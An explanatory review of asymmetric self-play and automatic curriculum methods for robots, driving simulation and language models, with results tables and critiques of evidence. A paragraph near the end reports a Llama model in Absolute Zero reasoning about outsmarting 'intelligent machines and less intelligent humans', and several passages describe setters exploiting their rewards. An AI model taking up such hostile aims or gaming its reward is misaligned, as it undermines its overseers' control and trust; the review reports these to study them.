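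This seems to conflict with Plappert and colleagues' finding that the simpler reward did no harm, but the two groups worked at very different scales. The Berkeley and UCLA group matched the published settings as closely as their computing resources allowed, using one graphics processor per run. OpenAI used more than 1,800 ordinary processors even for its smallest experiments. At that scale, Alice gets far more experience and may come across new kinds of goal often enough to move beyond a narrow range of them. OpenAI's success is therefore weak evidence that the method would work with little computing power.

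### Changing the task after training

*Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Robotic Manipulation through Automatic Task Generation* tests Bob's limits more directly. The researchers trained Alice and Bob, again with demonstrations, to move a 5-centimetre cube around a simulated workspace, then gave Bob six variations of the task. Some changed only the goals or the object. In others, the researchers locked the gripper shut, put a wall across the workspace or required Bob to put the cube into a box.

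They also tried reusing what Bob had learned. They built his policy from four smaller policies, called primitives, and a controller that sets each primitive's weight at every moment. After self-play, they froze the primitives and trained a new controller for each variation. The table compares this method with Bob as he was after self-play, and with an agent trained from scratch on each variation using hindsight experience replay, Andrychowicz and colleagues' technique for learning from failures. Success rates are averages over three runs.

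| Variation | Bob without further training | Bob's primitives with a new controller | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger workspace | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Goals always in the air | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Ball instead of a cube | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Goal inside a box | 0.27 | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| Gripper locked shut | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Wall in the way | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 |

Without further training, Bob did well with a larger workspace and with a ball, but almost never succeeded when a wall was in the way or he could not grip. His failures with the wall are not surprising, since he had never needed to go around anything and his inputs did not include the wall. Zero-shot generalisation here covers new goals and new objects that behave roughly like the old one, but not changes to the environment's rules that require a new strategy.

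Bob's skills were still useful in those cases. With a new controller, success on the wall task rose from zero to 98 per cent, while the agent trained from scratch never learned the task. The locked gripper was the exception, because Bob's primitives favoured grasping and an agent without those habits learned to push better.

### Real robot arms

The same researchers tried two of the retrained policies on a real Franka arm. The policy for the larger workspace succeeded in 83 per cent of 103 trials, the same rate as in simulation. The wall policy succeeded in 59 per cent of 36 trials, compared with 98 per cent in simulation. Most failures occurred when the target was at the edge of the area or the arm hit the cardboard wall. The policy's training had rewarded success but had not penalised collisions.

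This is good evidence that skills from self-play can transfer to a real robot, but the setup made the transfer easier. A motion-capture system tracked the object, so the robot did not have to find it by sight. The researchers had prepared for the transfer by giving Bob only positions as inputs, because contact and velocity readings would differ too much between simulation and reality. They also had to stop the gripper from going below a certain height, since the policies tended to press it against the table.

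Plappert and colleagues did not test Bob on a real robot arm. The repeat game needs a world that can be reset, so they suggested training Bob in simulation first. Bob could then be adapted with data from physical robots, or the simulator's physics could be varied during training so that Bob learns to cope with the variation.

*Generating Automatic Curricula via Self-Supervised Active Domain Randomization* (Raparthy, Mehta and colleagues, 2020) had already combined self-play with varied physics. Alice sets a goal in the default simulator. Before Bob's turn, a third learning component changes the physics, for example by making a puck more slippery or the robot's joints weaker. This component receives the same time-based reward as Alice, so it is rewarded for finding conditions that slow Bob down. The goals and the physics can then become harder together.

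Alice played a smaller part in this system than in the original game. Her movements came from an older copy of Bob's policy, and she learned from the game only when to stop. Bob learned from the environment's own reward for reaching goals. Because he faced different physics, Alice's success no longer proved that his task was possible. In one test, the researchers deliberately allowed settings that made the simulation unstable, and the learning component avoided them but random sampling did not.

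Raparthy and colleagues trained four policies for each of two small real arms, one that reaches for a point and one that pushes a puck, and gave each policy 25 trials without further training. They measured the final distance from the goal under various levels of friction and joint strength. In the pushing task, combining self-play with varied physics got the puck closer than either random physics or self-play with fixed physics. In the reaching task, the combination beat random physics but was about as good as, or slightly better than, self-play with fixed physics. An earlier method that varied the physics without self-play had even better reported results, though Raparthy and colleagues could not repeat its tests under the same conditions. Self-play therefore worked with real robots, but the experiments don't establish that it was the best way to train policies for them.

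### Driving among difficult drivers

Recorded traffic for training self-driving systems is plentiful but mostly uneventful, and staging near-accidents on real roads is dangerous. *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Zhang, Biswas and colleagues, 2024), from the self-driving company Waabi and the University of Toronto, used the method to create difficult traffic in simulation.

A driving task can't simply be an end state that the solver has to copy, because the difficulty lies in what the other cars do. The researchers therefore ran each scene twice. In the mixed run, the task-setter (which they call the teacher) drove some of the cars and the task-solver (the student) drove the rest. In the solo run, the task-setter drove them all. The rewards were

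R_setter = C_mixed − C_solo + β × (realism of both runs)

R_solver = −C_mixed + β × (realism of the mixed run)

C_mixed is the expected number of the solver's cars that crash in the mixed run, and C_solo is the expected number of all cars that crash in the solo run. The task-setter does best when it creates a situation in which the solver crashes but the task-setter itself could have escaped. Like Alice's demonstration, the solo run shows that the situation has a safe way out. The realism terms reward both agents for staying close to recorded human driving, and β sets the weight of these terms.

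The task-setter could cheat by driving aggressively in the mixed run and politely in the solo run. To prevent this, the program records the aggressive cars' movements in one run and replays them in the other, so both agents face the same traffic.

The equilibrium argument from the original game applies here in a weaker form. If the task-setter regularly escapes where the solver crashes, the solver could do better by copying the task-setter, so they are not at equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an ideal solver at equilibrium would pass every scenario that has a reasonably realistic solution. It might still crash where the only escape is very unlike human driving. Like the original guarantee, this one doesn't extend to real neural networks.

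The researchers trained policies on more than 1,000 highway recordings and tested them, without further training, on more than 100 hand-designed emergencies, such as a car cutting in or braking hard. They also trained and tested policies on Argoverse, a public dataset of urban driving. The table gives the percentage of collisions.

| Training method | Emergencies | Ordinary highway | Urban driving |
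|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating recorded drivers | 40.41 | 1.88 | 1.02 |
| Imitation with a penalty for collisions | 26.69 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Symmetric self-play | 13.65 | 0.99 | 8.12 |
| Searching for traffic that causes crashes | 12.65 | 1.42 | 1.16 |
| Asymmetric self-play | 8.16 | 0.00 | 0.24 |

Asymmetric self-play had the lowest rate in every column. Some of the gap in collisions between it and symmetric self-play may come from a difference in rewards rather than from the task-setter. The symmetric policy learned from a hand-written reward for progress and safety, without the term for human-like driving, and its cars ended up much farther from where the recorded drivers had gone.

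Tests with parts of the reward removed show why the tasks must be solvable. A solver trained without the solo-run term crashed in only 2.14 per cent of emergencies, compared with 8.78 per cent for the complete method in the same set of tests, so it would have seemed the better driver if only emergencies had been tested. But it also crashed in 1.75 per cent of ordinary highway scenes, where the complete method had no crashes, because training on hopeless situations had taught it to swerve violently when nothing was wrong.

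Zhang and colleagues also froze the solver and let only the task-setter continue learning. The task-setter's reward kept rising because it could keep exploiting the same weaknesses, but it became a worse driver than a task-setter whose solver kept improving. When both agents learned, the task-setter's reward stayed flat while the solver steadily improved. This supports the idea that the two agents push each other to improve, at least for the task-setter.

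The researchers also reused the task-setter to create training scenes for two new driving systems that sense the road with simulated laser scanners. After this training, neither system crashed in any of the emergencies. When trained instead on scenes from the search for crash-causing traffic, they had collision rates of 6.2 and 50.9 per cent. However, one system became very cautious and covered only about 62 per cent of the distance that an expert planner did on ordinary highways. All of these tests were in simulation.

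In *Diverse and Adaptive Behavior Curriculum for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the task-setter controls the surrounding traffic and aims for a chosen level of difficulty, adjusted to the solver's performance, rather than for failure. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) uses symmetric self-play and addresses the shortage of useful experience by prioritizing rare events such as turns and near-collisions.

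*DriveZero* (2026) compares training one car by itself with symmetric self-play, in which the same policy also drives up to ten other cars. Self-play gave no consistent advantage, even with twice as many training updates. Zhang and colleagues had predicted something like this, because copies of one driver with a shared aim learn to cooperate, which makes their traffic uneventful. The *DriveZero* experiment had no task-setter, so it doesn't show whether one would have helped.

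## How does it compare with other automatic ways of choosing training tasks?

Most alternatives drop the rule that the task-setter must perform its own tasks. A neural network or a sampling rule chooses the task, and only the task-solver acts in the environment. This saves the steps Alice would have used and allows tasks that the setter could never do itself. But the task may then be impossible, so each method needs another way to avoid hopeless tasks as well as trivial ones.

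### Looking for goals of middling difficulty

GoalGAN is the goal generator that Held and colleagues tested against Alice and Bob on a simulated ant. It relies on the solve rate s, which is the share of the solver's attempts at a task that succeed. A goal is worth practising if

0.1 ≤ s ≤ 0.9.

One network, the generator, turns random numbers into goals, such as positions on the floor. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell goals inside this band from all others, and the generator learns to produce goals that the discriminator classifies as inside it. In each round, two-thirds of the solver's practice goals are new and one-third are stored ones, which keep it from forgetting old skills. The program then labels each goal by the solver's results and updates both networks.

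The band is looser than it looks because the program judges most goals on four attempts or fewer. In practice, a goal passes if the solver has both succeeded and failed at it. With four attempts, a goal with a solve rate of 0.5 passes 87.5 per cent of the time, and one with a solve rate of 0.1 still passes about 34 per cent of the time. When the ant trained in a maze, only about 20 per cent of the generated goals had the right difficulty. Even so, the solver learned almost as fast as one trained by a procedure that drew goals at random, tested them and kept only those in the band. That procedure requires much more testing, so the generator seems useful mainly because it reduces the number of goals that have to be tested.

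Racanière, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Automated curricula through setter-solver interactions*, wanted goals of every difficulty. Their setter takes random numbers z and a desired solve rate f, with f drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and outputs a goal S(z, f). A third network, the judge, learns from the solver's results to predict J, the log-odds that the solver will succeed at a goal. Training minimises the sum of three losses, each averaged over many goals.

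| Loss | Formula | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | −log p(S⁻¹(g + ξ, f)) | Goals like those the solver has reached, even by accident |
| Feasibility | (J(S(z, f)) − log(f / (1 − f)))² | Goals as difficult as the setter was asked for |
| Coverage | log p(S(z, f)) | A wide spread of goals |

In the first formula, g is a goal that the solver has reached and ξ is a little noise. The setter can run backwards, so the program can work out which random numbers would have produced g and make them more probable. For the second formula, suppose the target solve rate is 0.9, which has log-odds of about 2.2. If the judge predicts that the solver has an even chance of reaching the setter's goal, the log-odds are zero and the loss is about 4.8.

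The main test was in a simulated room full of coloured objects. The solver had to find a given colour, or two given colours side by side, which sometimes meant carrying one object to another. Several combinations of the three losses were enough for single colours, but for pairs the solver did much worse if any one was missing. Racanière and colleagues also rebuilt GoalGAN. It matched their method when the solver only had to find a location, but it was less effective with colours, where most of the goals a generator can produce are impossible.

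They criticise the Alice and Bob game because it helps only if the tasks people care about resemble the ones Alice sets, and ensuring this may be as hard as the original problem. Their own method can include a fourth loss that moves the setter's tasks closer to a chosen set of targets. When the targets were pairs of 12 bright colours, a solver trained only on those pairs learned nothing. A solver trained with the ordinary setter eventually learned them, and one whose setter had the extra loss learned them much faster.

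AMIGo, from Campero and colleagues, measures difficulty by the solver's steps. The setter looks at the starting grid and names a tile, and the solver must change what is on it, for example by moving there or opening a door. If the solver takes t steps and the current threshold is t*, the setter's reward is

+0.7 if the solver succeeds with t ≥ t*, and −0.3 if it succeeds sooner or fails.

If a share q of the attempts are slow successes, the setter's average reward is 0.7q − 0.3(1 − q), or q − 0.3. This is positive only if the solver succeeds slowly more than 30 per cent of the time. Alice gets the most reward when Bob fails, whereas this setter gets a negative reward when the solver fails. The threshold t* rises by one step after the solver succeeds in more than t* steps ten times in a row.

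In addition to this rule, the complete method rewards the setter when the solver completes the target task and when the setter names a tile whose contents change from one episode to the next. Without either of these extra rewards, the solver never earned any reward on the four harder of the six test tasks.

Value disagreement needs no setter network at all. Zhang, Abbeel and Pinto (2020), in *Automatic Curriculum Learning through Value Disagreement*, train several networks to predict the solver's return on each goal. The program draws a batch of candidate goals at random and picks each with probability

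P(g) = δ(g) / Σ δ,

where δ(g) is the standard deviation of the predictions for goal g and the sum covers the batch. Suppose that three networks predict returns of −5, −5 and −6 for a mastered goal, −50, −49 and −50 for a hopeless one, and −10, −30 and −45 for a goal the solver has reached once or twice. The program would pick the last goal about 94 per cent of the time.

On most of 16 robot and maze tasks, agents learned faster with this rule than with the other ways of choosing goals that the researchers tried. The rule also beat GoalGAN on the two ant tasks, but so did goals drawn at random. Both were combined with hindsight experience replay, the technique for learning from failures, and GoalGAN was not, so the better learning algorithm may explain much of the gap.

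### Paying the setter for regret

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, let the setter build the whole environment. In their method, PAIRED, the setter lays out a maze by placing the agent, then the goal, then the walls one block at a time. Two solvers attempt the maze. Researchers keep the first (the protagonist), and the second (the antagonist) is there to show what was possible. The setter's reward is the regret:

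regret = U₂ − U₁,

where U₁ and U₂ are the scores of the first and second solvers. The second solver also earns the regret, and the first solver earns its negative.

The table compares this with a setter whose reward is the negative of the first solver's score. The scores are invented, and higher scores mean quicker solutions.

| Maze | First solver | Second solver | Reward for failure (−U₁) | Reward for regret (U₂ − U₁) |
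|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both solve it quickly | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Only the second solves it, quickly | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Only the second solves it, slowly | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Possible, but neither solves it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A setter rewarded for the solver's failure gets its maximum reward, zero, in each of the last four rows, and the surest way to get it is to wall off the goal. A setter rewarded for regret gets nothing for walling off the goal. Its reward is highest for the easiest maze that the second solver can complete and the first can't, much as Alice's is highest for the shortest task that Bob fails. The reward in the driving study is similar, because it subtracts the task-setter's own crashes from the solver's.

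As the fourth row shows, the setter gets no reward for a maze that neither solver can do yet, even if it would be good practice, so the setter has no reason to build mazes beyond the second solver's ability.

In training, each solver makes several attempts, and the program subtracts the first solver's average score from the second solver's best. This makes middling tasks pay even when the two solvers are equally good. If success scores 1 and failure 0, both have solve rate s, and the second solver makes four attempts, the expected regret is

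1 − (1 − s)⁴ − s.

The setter's reward is 0 for impossible tasks, 0.24 at a solve rate of 0.1, 0.44 at 0.5, 0.10 at 0.9 and 0 for mastered tasks. In this case, it favours roughly the same tasks as GoalGAN's band of intermediate solve rates.

### What the regret guarantee covers

Dennis and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, the first solver's policy is a minimax-regret policy. This means that its largest regret over all environments is as small as any policy can make it. The conditions are:

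- The setter and both solvers are at an equilibrium.
- The setter and the second solver could not do better even by changing together.

The proof treats the setter and the second solver as a single player, which makes the game zero-sum, so von Neumann's minimax theorem applies. The second condition matters because a harder maze may increase the reward only if the second solver learns to solve it at the same time. Without that condition, the first solver still does at least as well as the second in every environment, but this guarantees little if the second solver is weak.

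Another theorem gives two conditions under which minimising regret also leads to success. Some policy must succeed wherever success is possible, and the gap between the lowest success score and the highest failure score must be larger than the spread of scores within either group. A minimax-regret policy then succeeds wherever success is possible. The condition on scores holds, for example, if failures score 0 and successes score between 0.6 and 1, because the gap is 0.6 and the spread is 0.4.

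With the score that Campero and colleagues used in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds, minimising the largest regret can favour a policy that sometimes fails over one that always succeeds. A success scores between 0.1 and 1 depending on its speed, so the slowest success scores only 0.1 more than a failure but 0.9 less than the fastest success. Suppose one policy always succeeds, but is so slow in an easy maze that it scores 0.1 when 1 was possible, a regret of 0.9. Another is fast everywhere except in one hard maze, where it fails and the best possible score is 0.5. Its largest regret is 0.5, so minimising the largest regret favours the second policy.

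Like the guarantee for Alice and Bob, these results describe an equilibrium but don't show that training will reach one. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that training with several agents may not converge.

With PAIRED, the mazes became more complex as training went on, and the solver transferred better to mazes designed by people. The researchers trained five solvers with each method, tuned the shared settings equally for all methods, and gave each solver ten attempts at each test maze. In a maze called Labyrinth, solvers trained with PAIRED succeeded 40 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for those whose setter was rewarded when the solver failed and zero for those trained on random mazes. In a harder maze, the rates were 18 per cent, zero and zero. PAIRED was clearly better than the other methods, but its solvers still failed most of the time.

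### Two solvers and two setters

*It Takes Four to Tango* combines regret with a version of the Alice and Bob game. Alice and Bob now only solve goals, and each has a friendly setter, a network that proposes goals. If Alice and Bob score R_A and R_B on the same goal, Alice's setter earns R_A − R_B and Bob's setter earns R_B − R_A. In each round, both setters propose a goal, and each solver attempts its friendly setter's goal first and then the other setter's. The friendly setter's goal should usually be within the solver's reach, and the other goal should expose a weakness.

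Having two setters also helps with forgetting. Suppose that Alice and Bob both score 0.9 on a goal, and Bob's score then drops to 0.3. Alice's setter can now earn 0.6 by setting that goal again, which gives Bob the practice he needs. If Alice forgets it instead, Bob's setter has the same incentive. With only one setter, which earned R_A − R_B, Alice's lapse would make the goal less attractive just when she needed to practise it. (If both forget it equally, neither setter gains by bringing it back.)

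The setters store past goals and their regrets. The regrets go out of date as the solvers learn, so the program updates them from each solver's predictions of its score instead of replaying every goal. The setters also earn an entropy bonus for variety.

These additions mattered more than regret alone. In a task where an arm tosses a ball, a single setter rewarded only for regret kept choosing goals in the corners of the allowed space. Adding a second setter or a memory helped a little, but the entropy bonus improved results on random test goals much more. The researchers also tried measuring regret between two attempts by the same solver, but learning was much slower. They suspect that one solver's attempts are too alike to give the setter a useful reward.

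### Choosing from a fixed list

*Heterogeneous Adversarial Play in Interactive Environments* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, HAP, that goes back to rewarding the setter when the solver does badly. The setter's reward is the negative of the solver's return. People write a fixed list of tasks, such as opening a door with a key or making an iron pickaxe, and the setter assigns each one a probability based on a record of the last 100 episodes. The setter neither performs these tasks nor invents new ones.

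People can make sure that every task on the list is possible, but some may still be too hard for a beginner. If the solver averages 0.9 on one task, 0.4 on another and zero on a third, the setter does best by always choosing the third, even though the solver may learn nothing from it. Xu and colleagues report that some runs collapsed because of the setter's choices. They added three safeguards: an initial period when the solver tries every task, an entropy bonus for the setter, and a minimum probability for each task.

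Much of the method's performance depends on its safeguards. In MiniGrid, removing the entropy bonus lowered the average success rate from 0.527 to 0.467. Without the minimum probabilities, the solver often failed to learn the easy and medium-difficulty tasks, or forgot them. The warm-up period made little difference to the final score.

HAP also provides a recent test of whether a learned setter beats a simple rule. The rules in the table below are EXP3, a standard method for choosing among options with uncertain payoffs, and TSCL, which favours tasks on which the solver's performance is changing fastest. CRAFT and Crafter are simplified worlds inspired by Minecraft. The figures are average success rates.

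| Way of choosing tasks | MiniGrid | CRAFT | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAP's learned setter | 0.527 | 0.562 | 0.723 |
| EXP3 | 0.463 | 0.513 | 0.490 |
| TSCL | 0.443 | 0.307 | 0.423 |
| Easy-to-hard order chosen by people | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| No curriculum (PPO) | 0.367 | 0.426 | 0.693 |
| Human experts | 0.747 | 0.802 | 0.850 |

The learned setter had the highest average of the automatic methods in all three environments. In Crafter, though, it beat PPO, the learning algorithm its solver used, by only 0.03. Both simple rules did worse there than no curriculum. The paper's abstract claims only "performance parity" with the best existing methods.

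This comparison omits an obvious alternative, which is to estimate each task's solve rate, s, and favour the tasks with the highest learnability, s(1 − s). This is the variance of the reward, which is highest at a solve rate of 0.5 and zero for tasks that are never or always solved. EXP3 and TSCL use different rules, so beating them doesn't show that a learned setter would beat this one. GoalGAN was compared with a more similar but resource-intensive procedure, which tested random goals and kept those of intermediate difficulty. That procedure gave slightly better results than GoalGAN's learned generator. For a short list of tasks, the learnability rule would add very little overhead, because the program can estimate solve rates from ordinary practice.

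### Tests against the original game

Three of these groups ran some version of the Alice and Bob game themselves.

| Tested by | Environments | Version of the game | Tuning of the game | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held and colleagues | Ant in the open and in a maze, 10 runs each | Their own adaptation | None reported | Learned more slowly than with GoalGAN |
| Campero and colleagues | Six MiniGrid tasks, 5 runs each | The original researchers' code, reverse game | Searched three settings | Scored zero on all six |
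| *It Takes Four to Tango* | Five navigation, walking and arm tasks, 3 runs each | Rebuilt from the robot-arm study, with demonstrations | Reported the best of three versions | Generally did worse than the four-player method |

Zhang and colleagues also say that agents learn the ant tasks faster with value disagreement than with self-play. They compared their results with the curves that Held and colleagues had published, and did not run self-play themselves.

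The MiniGrid results look the most damaging. The next table compares the average rewards at the end of training for AMIGo, the original game and RND, an exploration bonus for unfamiliar states.

| Task | AMIGo | RND | Alice and Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| KeyCorridor S3R3 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0 |
| ObstructedMaze 1Dl | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0 |
| ObstructedMaze 2Dlhb | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0 |
| KeyCorridor S4R3 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0 |
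| KeyCorridor S5R3 | 0.44 | 0 | 0 |
| ObstructedMaze 1Q | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |

Campero and colleagues checked that the same program could learn two easier MiniGrid tasks, so broken code doesn't explain the zeros. But they tuned only three of its settings and left most of the others at their defaults, whereas they tuned 11 for AMIGo. AMIGo's setter also received part of the reward for the target task, while Alice received none. Without that reward, AMIGo failed on the four harder tasks too, so Alice may have failed on them less because she had to perform her goals than because she had no reason to move toward the target. The missing reward can't explain her failure on the two easiest tasks, which AMIGo still learned without it, though much more slowly. Even with the reward, AMIGo learned the hardest task in only one of five runs.

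*It Takes Four to Tango* tried harder to make its comparison fair by improving both Alice's reward and Bob's learning algorithm. But Alice still learned with PPO, which discards old experience, while the setters in the four-player method used a newer algorithm with a memory of past goals. Part of their advantage may come from that difference.

Held and colleagues also tested Baranes and Oudeyer's method and searched for good settings for it, but they describe no such search for Alice and Bob. In all three studies, the researchers were proposing a rival method, so they had more reason to tune their own. The results make it likely that the original game is a weak choice for hard exploration tasks with modest computing power. They are much less informative about how well it could do with careful tuning or at the scale of the OpenAI robot-arm study.

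### What performing the task adds, and what it costs

In the repeat game, Alice's tasks normally come with proof that they are possible. Regret gives the setter a reason to avoid impossible tasks, but it can still set them, and it may set many before it learns to avoid them. A goal generator also needs people to describe the space of possible goals. *It Takes Four to Tango* acknowledges this as a disadvantage compared with the original game, although describing the space lets people rule out unsafe goals in advance. Alice, by contrast, may leave the environment in a state that nobody wants, so someone may have to filter her goals afterwards.

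Alice also leaves a demonstration of how to do the task, and Bob needed these demonstrations to learn on the robot arms. GoalGAN, the setter-solver method and AMIGo provide no demonstrations, because their setters never act in the environment. PAIRED's second solver produces a solution whenever it succeeds, but the first solver doesn't learn from it. It seems natural to have the first solver learn from these solutions, as Bob does from Alice's, because the setter gets the most reward for mazes that only the second solver can solve.

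The drawback is that Alice can set only tasks she has learned to do, which takes practice. In *It Takes Four to Tango*, where the agents steered a point around some walls, Alice's goals clustered against the walls because she had not learned to get past them. A goal generator can choose a spot behind a wall in the first round of training, whereas Alice must first find a way there.

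## How is the method used to train language models?

In asymmetric self-play for language models, the tasks are usually questions. The task-setter writes a question, the task-solver answers it several times, and a verifier marks each answer right or wrong. The setter's reward usually depends on the solve rate, s, which is the fraction of answers marked right. Often one model plays both roles, with different instructions for each.

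Alice did her tasks herself, which proved they were possible, but a setter that only writes tasks doesn't prove they can be solved. It can ask for the largest prime number, leave out a fact the solver needs, or attach a wrong answer to a good question. The language models in SPIRAL didn't have this problem because they played games such as tic-tac-toe and poker, whose rules determine the winner. With written tasks, the verifier has to reject questions that have no answer and correctly mark the answers to the rest.

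Researchers have tried several kinds of verifier:

| Verifier | Where the right answer comes from | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Code execution | Running a program | Tasks that are valid but pointless |
| Proof checker | Any proof in which every step follows | Whether the theorem was worth proving |
| Majority vote | The solver's most common answer | Mistakes the solver makes consistently |
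| Source document | A passage that only the setter can read | The setter's misreading of the passage |
| Saved environment state | A state the setter has reached | A description that doesn't match the state |

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers on self-improving systems and ranks verifiers from formal checks, the strongest, down to a model's assessment of its own work. It reports that systems with stronger verifiers have improved more. The projects were very different, and the comparison was not controlled. Code and mathematics are the easiest subjects to verify, so some of the pattern may come from the subject rather than the verifier.

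### Absolute Zero

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on programming puzzles that the models wrote for themselves. People supplied no questions or answers. The system started from one program that returns its input unchanged, and the researchers note that it could have started with none.

Every puzzle involves a program, an input and an output. Suppose the program doubles each number in a list and adds up the results, so the input [1, 2, 3] gives 12. The system can turn this into three kinds of task:

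- Deduction: given the program and the input [1, 2, 3], predict the output.
- Abduction: given the program and the output 12, find an input that produces it.
- Induction: given some pairs of inputs and outputs and a short message about the program, write a program that fits.

One round of training goes as follows.

1. The setter, which Zhao and colleagues call the proposer, sees a few earlier tasks and writes a different one. For deduction and abduction, it writes a program and an input. For induction, it takes a stored program and writes new inputs for it, along with the message.
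2. Python runs the program, and the output completes the task. The system rejects programs that cause an error, return nothing, use certain risky packages or give different outputs when run twice.
3. The solver attempts the task several times, and its solve rate determines the setter's reward.
4. Python marks the answers. In abduction, it runs the program on the solver's input and accepts any input that gives the right output, so [6] is as good as [1, 2, 3]. In induction, it tests the solver's program on examples that the solver has not seen.
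5. Training updates the one model in both roles. It compares each reward with the average for the same role and the same kind of task, which makes six separate averages.

The solver earns 1 for a right answer, −0.5 for a wrong one in the right format and −1 for a formatting error.

Like Alice's demonstration, running the code guarantees that every task has an answer. The setter's own input solves the abduction task, and the stored program solves the induction task. But the solver may have no realistic way to find that answer, for example if the program scrambles its input in a way that is very hard to reverse. The system also doesn't restrict the message in an induction task, so the message could be misleading.

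Zhao and colleagues tested the models on coding and mathematics benchmarks that the training had not included. The table shows average percentage scores.

| Model | Coding before | Coding after | Mathematics before | Mathematics after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 | 55.2 | 27.5 | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Coder | 51.2 | 54.9 | 18.8 | 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 56.6 | 61.6 | 23.9 | 39.1 |
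| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 60.0 | 63.6 | 20.2 | 43.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 | 31.6 | 3.4 | 6.8 |

The Qwen models practised only on programs but improved more in mathematics than in coding. Zhao and colleagues contrast this with six models that other groups had trained on human-written coding problems, which gained only 0.65 points in mathematics on average. That average overstates Absolute Zero's advantage, because four of the six started from a version of Qwen that had already learned to follow instructions and scored 37.0 in mathematics, so they had less room to improve. The other two started from the same 7B Coder model as Absolute Zero and gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, still far less than Absolute Zero's 15.2.

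The 7B Coder model had a combined average of 50.4, 1.8 points above the best rival trained on human-written problems. It led because it did well in both subjects, although three models trained on human-written mathematics beat it in mathematics, the best of them with 45.8. Starting from the plain 7B model, Absolute Zero reached a combined average of 46.8, almost the same as the 46.7 of Qwen's own instruction-following version. Self-play therefore improved the model about as much as conventional further training did, without the data that such training uses. The model may not have learned much that was new to it, however, given the earlier finding that such a model does no better than its base model when both get many attempts.

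Zhao and colleagues also flagged some worrying reasoning in the Llama model, which wrote in one example that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They call this an "uh-oh moment" and say that such systems still need oversight. A few passages like this can't establish that self-play gave the model a hostile aim, because the training rewards a model for writing puzzles that defeat a solver, and the talk of outsmarting machines may partly reflect that. But they do show that checking a model's answers with Python doesn't limit the reasoning that leads to them.

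### Rewards based on the solve rate

In Absolute Zero, the setter's reward is 1 − s, where s is the solver's success rate, except that the reward is zero if the solver always fails. The other common reward is 1 − |2s − 1|, which is highest when the solver succeeds half the time.

| Solve rate (s) | 1 − s, with zero at both ends | 1 − \|2s − 1\| |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
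| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Unlike Alice's reward, both are zero when the solver always fails, because a written question may have no answer.

The first reward seems to push the setter toward questions that the solver almost never gets right, but the push is weaker than the table suggests. The system estimates s from a few attempts, and on a very hard question all of them may fail. If the true solve rate is s and the solver makes n attempts, the setter's average reward is

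1 − s − (1 − s)ⁿ.

With four attempts, this equals the expected regret in PAIRED when its two solvers are equally good. With eight attempts, the average is 0.47 at a solve rate of 0.1, 0.50 at 0.5 and 0.10 at 0.9. It peaks at about 0.65 near a solve rate of 0.26, so the setter does best with questions that the solver answers correctly about a quarter of the time.

The argument for the second reward is based on learnability, s(1 − s), which also peaks when the solve rate s is 0.5. But both rewards use the solve rate to measure difficulty, which works only if the verifier marks the answers correctly.

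### R-Zero and majority voting

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) designed *R-Zero* to work without a code executor or any other outside check. The setter, called the challenger, writes mathematics questions, and the solver's most common answer to each question counts as the correct one.

R-Zero starts with two copies of the same base model and trains them in turn:

1. The setter trains for five steps while the solver stays fixed. The solver answers each question ten times, and the setter earns 1 − |2s − 1|, where s is now the share of answers that agree with the most common one.
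2. The setter loses some of this reward if its questions resemble one another. If a quarter of the questions in a batch fall into one group with similar wording, each of them loses 0.25.
3. The setter writes 8,000 questions, and the solver again answers each one ten times. The system keeps a question only if between three and seven answers agree with the majority.
4. The solver trains on these questions for 15 steps. It earns 1 for giving the majority answer and 0 for anything else.

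Suppose the solver answers a question ten times, giving 12 five times, 15 three times and something else twice. The official answer is 12, and the setter gets the full reward because exactly half the answers agree. If the true answer is 15, training makes the solver less likely to give it.

The choice of setter reward matters more here than in Absolute Zero. A meaningless question might get ten different answers, for an agreement of 0.1. With a reward of 1 − s, the setter would earn 0.9 for it. With R-Zero's formula it earns 0.2, and the filter then removes the question. Huang and colleagues say that very low agreement often means a question is ambiguous or badly posed. But a bad question can still get through if about half the answers agree.

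To find out how often the majority was right, the researchers used stronger models as judges. GPT-4o judged 200 questions from each of the first three rounds. In separate tests they used Gemini, and they also tried training one model in both roles. The table shows the percentage of official answers that were correct. (The judge for the last column was apparently Gemini too, since the paper compares it with the same figures for two models.)

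| Round | Two models, judged by GPT-4o | Two models, judged by Gemini | One model in both roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.0 | 71.0 | 63.4 |
| 2 | 69.0 | 56.2 | 46.6 |
| 3 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 32.6 |
| 4 | not tested | 42.2 | 33.8 |

The two judges differ by 8 to 14 points and both can make mistakes, so the exact accuracy is uncertain, but both found a steep fall. The questions were also getting harder. By GPT-4o's marking, the first-round solver got 59 per cent of the first-round questions right but only 47 per cent of the third-round ones. Huang and colleagues suspect that sharing one model makes the labels worse because the model is overconfident about its own questions.

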